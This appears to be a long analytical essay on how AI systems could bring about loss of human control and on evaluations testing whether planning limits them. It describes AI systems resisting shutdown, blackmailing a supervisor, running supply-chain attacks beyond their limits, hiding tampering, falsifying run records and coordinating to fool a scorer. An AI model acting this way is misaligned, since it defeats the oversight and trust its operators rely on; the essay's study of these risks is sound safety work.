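Deciding whether to attempt a takeover is much simpler for a system that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. It can ignore the small chance of failure, and if it has scruples about one method, it can probably find another. Such an easy takeover would presumably also be quick, so the system would need less patience to find it worthwhile. The goal horizon that makes a system dangerous therefore depends partly on how well people have protected the things it might take.

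Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the unlimited future, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage power-seeking on a large scale. But customers will also want help growing a company over five years or managing a pension. Long-term goals could also appear by accident. A developer might train a system to avoid harm and get one that tries to prevent harm in the distant future. Carlsmith thinks this arguably happened in experiments by Redwood Research and Anthropic with the model Claude.

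### How short-term training can produce long-term behaviour

Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that training on short episodes might accidentally produce a system with long-term goals. They consider this an easier problem than making sure a system's long-term goals are the right ones. Such goals could develop, for example, in an agent that starts by cheating.

1. A company scores a coding agent on the first hour after its code goes live, partly by counting complaints from users.
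2. Training makes high scores more likely, however the agent gets them. It can write good code, but it can also delete complaints.
3. A month later, the company discovers the deleted complaints, marks those runs as failures and trains the agent on them.
4. The agent stops deleting complaints. It may have learned to leave them alone, or it may have learned to leave them alone unless nobody will ever find out.

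If the AI system learned to avoid discovery, its behaviour depends on what people will find months later, although the company intended it to depend only on outcomes in the first hour. Later checks, followed by more training, could extend the system's time horizon further.

Selection could have the same effect even if no agent changed its goals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company trains 100 versions of an agent. Ninety care only about today's score and cheat when they can. Six are honest. The other four have goals that reach years ahead, and they behave well because they expect a check. If the check removes all ninety cheats, the share with long-term goals rises from 4% to 40%. The company can't tell these four from the six honest agents by their records.

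This argument gives a reason to doubt that training on short objectives produces short-term systems. It doesn't show that long-term systems plan better than people do, so the case against the second hypothesis still holds in principle. But in practice, the same pressure may act on every agent that companies train, including the short-term assistants people were counting on for defence.

Companies have good reasons to stop the process early. A company whose agent deletes complaints loses customers, so it has a more direct interest in finding the cause than a factory that pollutes someone else's river. It can use late checks only to measure how often the agent cheats, and keep the results out of training. Hiding every trace of tampering for months is also much harder than deleting a complaint, so some cover-ups would fail while people could still respond. The danger is greatest if companies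 settle for whatever makes the visible problem go away, since that is usually cheaper than finding the cause.

In a more speculative version, the agent never gets caught. A system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to score well in training, because a low score might lead developers to change that goal. Many long-term goals are therefore consistent with high training scores, but only a few short-term goals are. This counting argument has the same weakness as Krakovna and Kramar's, because training may not select at random among the goals consistent with high scores.

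Short-term goals can also add up to long-term behaviour without any change in the model. For example, a harness could prompt a model each morning to write the plan that would most increase a company's profits over ten years, carry out the first step, and stop. Each day's goal ends that evening, but over the years the company behaves as if someone were pursuing ten-year profits. Barak and Edelman define an agent's goal as the simplest explanation of its past actions, so by their definition the model and harness together have a long-term goal. An assessor therefore can't classify the system as short-term just because its developers trained the model on short tasks.

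An arrangement like this is easier to oversee than a secret long-term goal, because the plan is written down every day and someone can read it or change the instruction. The model has no goal of its own that depends on tomorrow's plan. But the plan could still include a step that makes the process harder to switch off, if keeping it running would raise forecast profits.

### Whether the helpers can be trusted

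Barak and Edelman's proposed defence also relies on short-term systems doing what people ask. Carlsmith partly supports them. Looking for hidden weaknesses in code, or judging whether another system's action is suspicious, doesn't seem to require caring about the distant future. A short-term monitor also has little reason to join another system's ten-year scheme.

A monitor that cares only about today's rating has as little reason to stop another AI system from gaining power as to help it. It will approve a dangerous action if approval gets the better rating. People could catch this by checking samples of its work, but only where they can judge the work themselves. Carlsmith expects that restricting a superintelligent system would take work of roughly superintelligent quality, which people might have to get from other AI systems that are themselves dangerous. He also mentions a possibility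 he considers marginal, that a system with a very short horizon might help another gain power because it suspects it is in a simulation whose operators will reward it immediately for helping.

This seems the most damaging reply to Barak and Edelman, because it holds even if they are right about goals and prediction. A long-term system doesn't have to plan better than people with loyal assistants if those assistants are careless. The reply still depends on there being a long-term system to exploit that carelessness, while the routes below do not.

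### Access that short-term agents leave behind

A swarm is a group of AI agents that share information and divide work among themselves. Suppose a software company runs a swarm in which each agent's goal ends when its job does. To avoid waiting for permission to use a database, one agent creates a second administrator account. It finishes the job and leaves a note about the account in the swarm's shared memory. Later agents read the note and use the account. After a year, the swarm has a great deal of access that nobody granted it, although no agent ever planned more than an afternoon ahead.

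A later model with longer-term goals, or an outside attacker, might use this access to do with a short plan what would otherwise have required a long one. The company might also train its next model on records of successful jobs, including those in which agents took extra access, and the new model could learn to do the same. Carlsmith considers it a real possibility that training leads a system to value power for its own sake, not just for its usefulness. He sets such cases aside because they depart from the traditional argument, which relies on power being useful for most goals. Arguing for them would require showing how training forms particular motives.

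When a story involves many AI systems, Carlsmith also asks why they would be able and willing to act together or, if they need to go rogue separately within the same period, why this would happen before people can respond to the early cases. Leftover access partly avoids the timing problem, because an account created in March still exists in October unless someone closes it. Copies of the same model are also likely to share faults.

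How much access builds up depends on how quickly people remove it. If a swarm does 1,000 jobs a day, and one job in 10,000 leaves an unauthorised account behind, three new accounts appear in a 30-day month. If the company finds and closes a tenth of these accounts each month, the number levels off at about 30, compared with about 6 if it closes half. Ordinary security work can therefore reduce this danger considerably, even if nobody can change how the agents behave.

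Even thirty forgotten accounts fall far short of loss of control. Someone or something has to use them for a purpose, and using them to take power from people who resist would still require planning. Leftover access probably does more to worsen other dangers than to cause a catastrophe on its own.

People can also create the opportunity themselves. A company might gradually give an assistant control over payments, staff accounts and the server that calculates its performance score, with a sensible reason for each step. An assistant that cares only about today's score would have no reason to work towards this position. Once it has that control, though, it may need only a step or two to change its score and lock out the staff who would correct it, so even a very impatient agent could find this worthwhile. It would have no reason to keep control once the score was safe, which limits the harm,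 but it could still do a lot of damage in a day at a company that moves money or runs machinery.

### Bids for power that cannot succeed

The conditions on incentives describe a system that judges its chances sensibly, but Carlsmith notes that AI systems, like people, can behave irrationally. A system that overrates its chances might try to seize power it has no chance of keeping.

In the example with invented values, an attempt made sense only if the agent put its chances of success above 36%. Suppose a system with the same preferences estimates its chances at 50%. It would then value the attempt at 25, compared with 10 for carrying on as normal. If its true chance is 1%, the attempt is worth about −29.

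Such a system would be good at individual steps but bad at judging where they lead. o1-preview showed this combination when it wrote full plans for block puzzles that had no solution. Today's models plan much better, but puzzles have exact rules, whereas a system predicting how a whole society would respond to it would have almost no experience to learn from. The unpredictability that Barak and Edelman find reassuring could make this kind of mistake more likely.

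The chance of an attempt also depends on the number of systems. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of overestimating their odds of success badly enough to make an attempt. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them tries. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so attempts might instead come in clusters separated by long periods without any.

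An AI's attempt to take control can do serious and irreversible damage even if it has no chance of succeeding. For example, an agent that runs a hospital's computers might learn that the hospital is about to replace it and lock out the administrators, without considering that they could cut the power. If the administrators took two days to regain control, staff would have no patient records during that time, and patients could die as a result.

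Someone estimating the chance of a permanent takeover can give this route little weight, because an attempt that can't succeed doesn't end human control. Such an attempt might even lower the risk by alerting people to the problem. Carlsmith also points out that if power-seeking made no sense for the systems involved, it would be much less clear why many different ones would converge on it. But a hospital deciding whether to use the agent still has to consider those two days, despite the agent's poor strategic judgement.

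### When people supply the plan

Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, had no goals of its own. People chose the target, gathered the intelligence and planned the attack. With more capable AI, a political faction could do something similar on a much larger scale. Its members could divide a plan to seize power into jobs of a few hours each, such as breaking into a ministry's network or writing propaganda for one district, and decide after each job what to do next. The AI system would need only a short task horizon and no goals beyond the current job, but the faction would need it to be willing to help or find a way around its refusals.

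Carlsmith's conditions don't cover people using AI to take control of others, because he doesn't count an arrangement as an AI agent if people are a significant part of it. Barak and Edelman call human misuse of AI a real risk and set it aside, but their argument gives a reason to worry about it. If people with short-term AI systems can match any long-term system, they will be among the most powerful actors in the world, and some of them may want to control everyone else.

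This is arguably ordinary tyranny with better tools, which societies have some experience of resisting. Conspirators send messages and move money, and investigators know how to look for both. A small group can also direct only so many AI systems at once, though it can direct more as task horizons grow, because a system that can work alone for a week needs less supervision than one that needs new instructions every hour. Better planning would therefore make this danger worse, but even a system that plans quite badly can contribute to it.

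### Losing control without anyone taking it

People have influence over companies and governments partly because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of this work better or more cheaply, institutions could depend less on people and give less weight to what they want. This process, often called gradual disempowerment, could leave people unable to direct their own societies even if no AI system sought power.

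A hypothetical town council uses an AI system to draft its budget. The councillors check the early drafts closely, but after three good years they approve the drafts unread, and after ten nobody on the staff could write a budget without the system. A neighbouring town that keeps drafting its budget by hand pays more and loses businesses. Testing the AI system for power-seeking would find nothing, because it has done what people asked every time.

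This route needs only short-term planning by people who want to save money this year. It would end in a permanent loss of control only if AI systems replaced people in nearly all the work that gives humans influence, those who held back lost out to competitors, and people failed to protect themselves politically while they still could.

People might well notice the change. They would still vote and own property while it was happening, and if AI systems did what people asked, people could ask them for help designing institutions that keep people in charge. Barak and Edelman think it unlikely that sensible company boards would trust an AI chief executive blindly. But the councillors never decided to trust their system blindly either. They stopped reading the drafts after a run of good ones, and going back became harder each year.

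An assessor can learn very little about this danger from the system alone, because the danger depends much more on how many institutions use similar systems and whether those institutions could still manage without them.

### What each route needs from the AI system

The table lists the minimum that each route seems to require of the AI system itself. These are rough judgements, because nobody has measured the horizons for most of these cases.

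| Route | Planning horizon | Task horizon | Goal horizon | Who makes the long plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate takeover | Long, unless power is very easy to take | Long, and against opposition | Probably more than a month | The AI system |
| Tampering that training pushes further ahead | Short at first, then longer | Long enough to hide the evidence | One task at first, then months or years | Nobody at first, later the AI system |
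| Daily steps from a ten-year plan | Long | One day's work | One day for the model, years for the whole system | The model and harness together |
| Access that agents leave behind | A few steps | Hours | One task | A later system or an attacker, if anyone |
| Misuse of access that people granted | One or two steps | Minutes or hours | One task | Nobody |
| A bid that cannot succeed | Long enough to start, too short to foresee failure | Hours or days | Long enough to want the power | Nobody has a workable one |
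| People using AI to seize power | Short | Hours | One job | People |
| Gradual disempowerment | Short | Long enough to replace workers | One job | Nobody |

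## Testing whether planning is what holds a system back

Even when a route to loss of control needs a long plan, better planning makes an AI system more dangerous only if planning is what the system lacks. An agent that could already plan a takeover but has no reason to attempt one would not become much more dangerous if it planned better. An assessor can run experiments to look for the bottleneck, which is the missing factor that would make a dangerous outcome much more likely if it alone improved.

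### Changing one factor at a time

The assessor puts the system in a situation where it could do something harmful and counts how often it does. They then change one factor, keep everything else the same, and count again. Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices, and the harmful act is moving money to an account nobody approved. If the agent rarely does this, there could be several reasons.

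| What the agent may lack | How that would look | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | It can't work out how to move the money | Give it a plan |
| Motive | The money would not help with anything it is trying to do | Give it a goal that conflicts with the company's |
| Opportunity | It can read invoices but not pay them | Give it access to payments |
| Technical skill | It knows what to do but can't operate the payment software | Give it a tool that does this step |
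| Judgement | It misjudges what it may do, or whether anyone will notice | Tell it the relevant facts |
| Consistency | It starts but loses track, or behaves differently each time | Remind it of its plan at every step |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, similarly treats secret keeping and "careful and decisive action" as separate capabilities.

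Giving the agent a plan removes the need to plan, but it also brings the harmful act to the agent's attention, and the agent might take it as permission. A careful assessor would therefore add a version of the test that mentions the act without explaining how to do it. If the mention raises the rate of the harmful act as much as the full plan does, the agent was missing the idea or the permission rather than the ability to plan.

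Changing one factor at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. For example, the invoice agent might move the money in 1% of runs with neither a plan nor a conflicting goal, 1% with only a plan, 2% with only a conflicting goal, and 30% with both. An assessor who tested the two factors only separately would conclude that neither mattered.

Most published comparisons change the model instead, because that is easy. But a newer model may plan better, write better code and have different inclinations, so a higher rate of harm doesn't show which of these differences caused it.

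### Small acts with many factors varied

The most systematic experiment of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, built 11 test environments in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, a model working as a security analyst could fail to report that an AI system had copied itself out of the company's control. The researchers varied 12 factors independently and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 language models.

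Six of the factors were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a system that pursues a goal intelligently. They included a conflict between the model's goal and people's goals, a threat to replace the model, the chance of human review, and whether the act would achieve anything. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material in the scenario.

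Järviniemi and colleagues compared odds and not percentages, because a rise from 1% to 5% means more than a rise from 50% to 54%. The first multiplies the odds by about 5.2 and the second by about 1.2. They fitted this formula, in which P is the chance of an unsanctioned act:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b sets the rate for a given model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor F. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it either to act independently or to consult people. Overall, the strategic and non-strategic factors explained the behaviour about equally well.

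Whether the act would work was not among the four factors with the largest effects. A model that chooses an act for its consequences should choose it much less often when it would not work. The modest effect suggests that foresight was not the main cause of much of this behaviour, although a model might instead have failed to notice that the act was useless.

More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, but the trend varied a lot between models, and the researchers are less confident in it than in their results for individual models. If the trend holds, the models that plan best are also the ones whose behaviour depends most on having a motive. Switching to a model that plans better would then also change sensitivity to motive, making it harder to tell which of the two caused a difference in behaviour.

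The study shows little about long plans because each harmful act took a single step, such as leaving out a message or marking an alert as spam. Its formula also adds the effects of the factors together, so it would not reveal an interaction between factors, like the one between the plan and the conflicting goal in the invoice example.

### Blackmail and shutdown

Anthropic's June 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*, tested 16 models in staged company settings. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes its best-known scenario, in which Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

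This required very little planning. The model had to read the emails, connect two facts and write a message, which is perhaps three steps. The same inbox gave it a motive, a deadline and a means of pressure. The result therefore shows that a model may take a harmful option when one is readily available, but not whether this model would have spent weeks looking for something to use against the supervisor.

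Thorstad reports a simpler test by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. They asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems and to run a command after each one to get the next. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

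Changing the instructions had a large effect:

| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% to 95% | 88% to 95% | 88% to 95% |
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | not given | not given | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | not given | not given | 2% |

A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to use the command. This eliminated the resistance. Telling the models the reason for the shutdown, that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, also eliminated it. If the models had been trying to survive, that news should have made them resist more. A better explanation is that they saw finishing the maths problems as their job and were unsure what the shutdown notice required of them.

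Thorstad adds that the test involved no significant harm, that it was one study of one task, and that the resistance that continued despite a clear instruction came largely from one of the 13 models. These are good reasons not to infer that AI systems will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. They are less reassuring for someone running an agent today, because people will not always give clear enough instructions.

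Planning ability was clearly not what limited Palisade's models. To resist, a model only had to interfere with one script on a computer where it could already run commands. The same models went from nearly always resisting to hardly ever resisting without losing any ability to plan.

### An attack with many stages

AISI's September 2026 simulation involved a much longer harmful act. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, along with two older OpenAI models. The models were supposed to carry out a security test within certain limits, but they could also go outside those limits and attack software that other people depend on (a supply-chain attack). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity, and all the targets were simulated.

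*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how Astra chose a piece of outside software, prepared harmful code, created false identities, made harmless contributions to gain a reviewer's trust, and used other false identities to support its own submission until the reviewer accepted it. There were at least five stages, each of which could take many actions, and the early ones were useful only because of the later ones. Of the staged tests described here, this one gives the best evidence that a model can carry a harmful plan through several stages and past a person who might stop it.

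Astra had some help, because its run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The summary suggested that the permitted approaches would not work, which gave the model a reason to look for another. But nobody had given it a means of attack, whereas in the blackmail scenario the emails contained one.

The gap in completion rates between Astra and Sol could come from ability or willingness, so it doesn't show that planning made the difference. A model's completion rate is the chance that it starts an attack multiplied by the chance that it finishes one it has started. Sol would complete an attack in roughly 6% of runs if it started one in 30% and finished about a fifth of those, and ability would then be the limit. It would have about the same completion rate if it started an attack in only 6.3% of runs and always finished, but the limit would then be willingness.

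OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. If Astra was also less willing than Sol in AISI's test, its higher rate there must have come from greater ability. However, training may have improved Astra's behaviour on ordinary coding tasks but not in a security test where the permitted routes had failed.

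A later AISI test compares the models' ability more directly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had told all the models to do this and given them the same access, so Sol must have lacked some ability rather than a motive. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra only the objective, so it had to form hypotheses about the network, test them, and build or repair its own tools. Its median run took 42.6 hours.

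The network had automated defences but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, so the result shows sustained problem-solving only against fixed obstacles. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result does not show whether Sol lacked a good plan or the technical skill to carry one out.

Astra's behaviour in the September simulation suggests that its judgement was also weak. Unlike the older models, which never asked for permission before attacking, Astra often did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target outside those limits. A person answering "no" might have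 prevented some of the attacks, however well Astra could plan them.

### Contrived scenarios and models that recognise tests

Critics of staged tests object that researchers can get a model to do almost anything if they keep adjusting the scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues faced this problem because the first versions of their environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, and they had to change the environments until some appeared.

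Searching for bad behaviour in this way can also create false explanations for it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs whatever the scenario, and researchers write 20 scenarios that threaten to replace it and run each one 50 times. There is about an 80% chance that at least one scenario will produce three or more cases of misbehaviour. If the researchers pick that scenario, remove the threat and run it again, they will probably see about one case. They might then conclude that the threat caused the misbehaviour, although it had no effect. To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues judged each adjustment by its average effect across random combinations of factors, and they also chose the models at random.

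Unsanctioned behaviour also appears in tests that nobody designed to provoke it. AISI, which defines cheating much as METR does, found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. These evaluations measure skill rather than loyalty. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports cheating in 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Contrived scenarios can't fully explain these cases, although many may have been minor.

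Replaying a real incident also avoids the objection. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The attack failed. Anthropic later restarted the run from one point in the record and changed only the model. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

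This comparison comes closer than AISI's simulation to isolating willingness to attack. Every model inherited the same task, access and history, and each model only had to start the attack, which takes much less skill than finishing one. But Anthropic was replaying a situation in which it already knew Mythos 5 had attacked, so the comparison partly favours the other models. One of them might attack in other situations where Mythos 5 would not. A model could also have failed to start an attack because it didn't come up with the idea.

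The other common objection is that a model may realise it is being tested. It might then behave better than it would in real use, or attack freely because it believes nobody can get hurt. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers this the main limitation of its Astra simulation, and OpenAI acknowledges it as a limitation of its own alignment tests. AISI has built a tool that imitates real working conditions more closely, but a more realistic test only makes a model less likely to realise it is being tested.

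AISI used replays to examine the belief that nobody can get hurt. It gave Mythos 5 a summary of the model's actions so far and repeatedly edited that summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attack did not fall. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry on. It often justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, and it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI calls this motivated reasoning and saw it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models.

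Anthropic found something similar in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software library. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the record to make that evidence clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

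So bad behaviour in a test is still a concern when the model thought it was being tested, because a model that wrongly believes it is being tested can behave the same way in the real world. The replays don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, since Anthropic had disabled the safeguards it uses with its generally released models. They do suggest that ignorance of the consequences was not holding Mythos 5 back, because giving it the relevant facts made no difference.

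### Whether long errors add up to a goal

A long harmful plan also requires consistency. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The researchers gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Suppose three agents order stock for a shop. The right order is always 100 boxes, and each agent alternates between two amounts.

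| Agent | Orders | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 98 and 114 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 64% |

All three have the same average squared error. Agent A always orders too much, as it would if it wanted a fuller storeroom than the owner does. Agent B orders erratically. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence" and use it to measure how far a system's failures lack a consistent direction.

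The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder tasks take longer, which might explain this, so the researchers divided the attempts at each task into a shorter and a longer half. Variance made up a considerably larger share of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt.

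Making models larger did not reliably fix the problem. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

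Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If that is right, a takeover that requires months of steady effort is less likely, and improving consistency would help a system more than improving planning.

The evidence for this is limited, partly because the tasks had clear right answers. The researchers believe that none of the tasks meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They warn that if developers train a system towards a badly chosen objective, bias could dominate as the system improves. The experiments don't cover that situation, which is the most relevant one to power-seeking. The frontier models the researchers tested also date from 2025.

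The measure can also hide consistent behaviour within a single run. If an attack is scored as 1 and no attack, the right result, as 0, Astra's attack rate of 29.2% gives a bias² of 0.085 and a variance of 0.207, so variance makes up 71% of the error. Astra looks mostly incoherent by this standard, yet in each run where it attacked, it carried the attack through several stages to the end. A system that pursues a harmful goal on three days out of ten is inconsistent from day to day, but it can still do a great deal of harm.

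Consistency between runs matters more when a plan has to survive many restarts. Suppose a scheme needs ten sessions, and the agent has to decide again in each one whether to continue. If the decisions are independent and it continues 29% of the time, its chance of getting through all ten is about 1 in 240,000. At 83%, the chance is about 1 in 6. Notes can make the decisions less independent, because a summary of what the agent has already done may lead it to carry on. Mythos 5 received such a summary in AISI's replays, and it continued attacking even after AISI edited the summary to discourage further attacks.

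Hägele and colleagues find that correcting errors by averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent usually can't average its actions in the world, since it can't take most of them back, but it can check its work and try again, and the coding tasks allowed some of this. Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that incoherence should be expected, because only a vanishingly small share of possible systems of this general kind steadily pursue a fixed goal. This argument has the same weakness as the counting arguments for power-seeking, which is that developers don't pick a system at random.

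### The experiment that is missing

The studies differ in what they changed, and so in what they can say about bottlenecks. The step counts below are rough.

| Study | What changed | Factor it mainly isolates | Length of the harmful act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Twelve features of the situation | Motive and instructions | One step |
| Anthropic's blackmail scenario | Mainly the pressure on the model | Motive, with the means close at hand | About three steps |
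| Palisade's shutdown test and DeepMind's replication | The wording of the instructions | Understanding of what people want | One or two steps |
| AISI's simulation with Astra | The model | None, since ability and willingness both changed | At least five stages |
| AISI's company network | The model, with the goal supplied | Ability, without separating planning from skill | Many hours of work, on instruction |
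| Anthropic's replay | The model, from a fixed point | Willingness to start | The first step of a long attack |
| AISI's replay | Facts about the target | Judgement about harm | The continuation of a long attack |
| Hägele and colleagues | The length of the work and the size of the model | Consistency | No harmful act |

None of these studies kept the model and its motive fixed while changing only whether it had a plan, and none varied how many steps it needed to reach the means of doing harm. An experiment could do both in a simulated company. In one version, the agent might find the password it needs in an open file. In others, getting the same password would take 10 or 40 steps, each useful only because it leads to the next. Half of the agents in each version would receive a plan.

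Here is one invented set of results, showing how often the agent completes the harmful act:

| Steps needed | No plan | Plan supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 8% | 18% |
| 40 | 1% | 15% |

In this case planning would be the bottleneck only for distant opportunities, so an assessor should expect a better planner to be more dangerous mainly where power is hard to reach. If the right-hand column fell as steeply as the middle one, the agent would be failing to carry out plans or losing interest in them. If both columns stayed near zero but rose sharply once the agent had a conflicting goal, motive would be the bottleneck. Recording when the agent starts and when it finishes would help distinguish these cases.

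Such an experiment would need many runs because the acts are rare. Researchers would need about 370 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 6% at the usual standard of statistical significance. That would take a long time if each run lasted Astra's 42.6 hours, so they might begin with shorter tasks.

An easier first test could use AISI's company network, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time even though the instructions supplied the goal. AISI could give Sol an outline of a route that worked for Astra and leave all the technical work to Sol. If Sol then succeeded, that would show it had lacked a plan, while another failure would mean it probably lacks the skill or consistency to follow one.

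## Reading an incident for evidence of planning: the attack on Hugging Face

In the staged tests, researchers chose the situation and mostly watched one agent at a time. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of the main objections to staged tests, that researchers adjust the scenario until the agents misbehave, doesn't apply to this incident. But its causes are harder to establish because nobody controlled the conditions.

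Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the other, and it reports findings from the agents' messages and chains of thought. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

### An impossible task and a message board

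OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent receives a target program and must use one specified weakness in it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Under the instructions, other methods would not count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, intending each to work alone. It switched off the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could see the models' full ability.

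The benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible, because the designated weakness gave no way of reaching the flag. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part in the incident. Being stuck with plenty of time left seems to have triggered their behavior.

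The agents installed software through a shared service, and some noticed traces of other agents using it. Late on 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board.

Starting the board took very little foresight. The first agent only had to think that somebody might read its note and reply, and it may not have needed even that. OpenAI later discovered that agents had been leaving each other notes in the same service during training since May, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. About 95% of the agents on the board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A learned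 habit therefore explains the start of the board about as well as planning does.

### Days of work based on a mistake

Within an hour, one agent suggested a way to calculate the correct flag for every task, and another later confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted these flags and passed. They didn't because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would examine the record of each run and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check.

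So the agents spent days carrying out elaborate plans to fool a check that didn't exist. An agent couldn't easily discover this mistake, because its run ended when it submitted an answer and it never learned its score.

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes. This successor then became one of the main organisers and handed out work on three projects: replacing the target programs with easier versions, falsifying the records of what agents had done, and tampering with the scoring. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to the successor.

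The group was unevenly organised. Agents could veto a proposal or ask others to hold off, and this sometimes worked well. When the agent responsible for a shared file went missing, a teammate tested a spare copy, announced a countdown and took over only when nobody objected. But another agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

The project to replace the targets gives the clearest evidence of planning several steps ahead. For it to work, the agents had to build a version of the program that they could exploit using the designated weakness, put it where the evaluation might load it, trigger a restart to load it, exploit it in the approved way, and submit the flag. They managed the first two steps but never the third. Neither step was useful without the later ones, so an agent that valued only immediate progress would have had no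 reason to take them. The investigators could not establish whether the plan could have worked.

The agents falsified some records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, show one command where the agent actually ran another. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials, though they point out that extensive falsification might have been harder to spot.

### The attack and what the agents wanted from it

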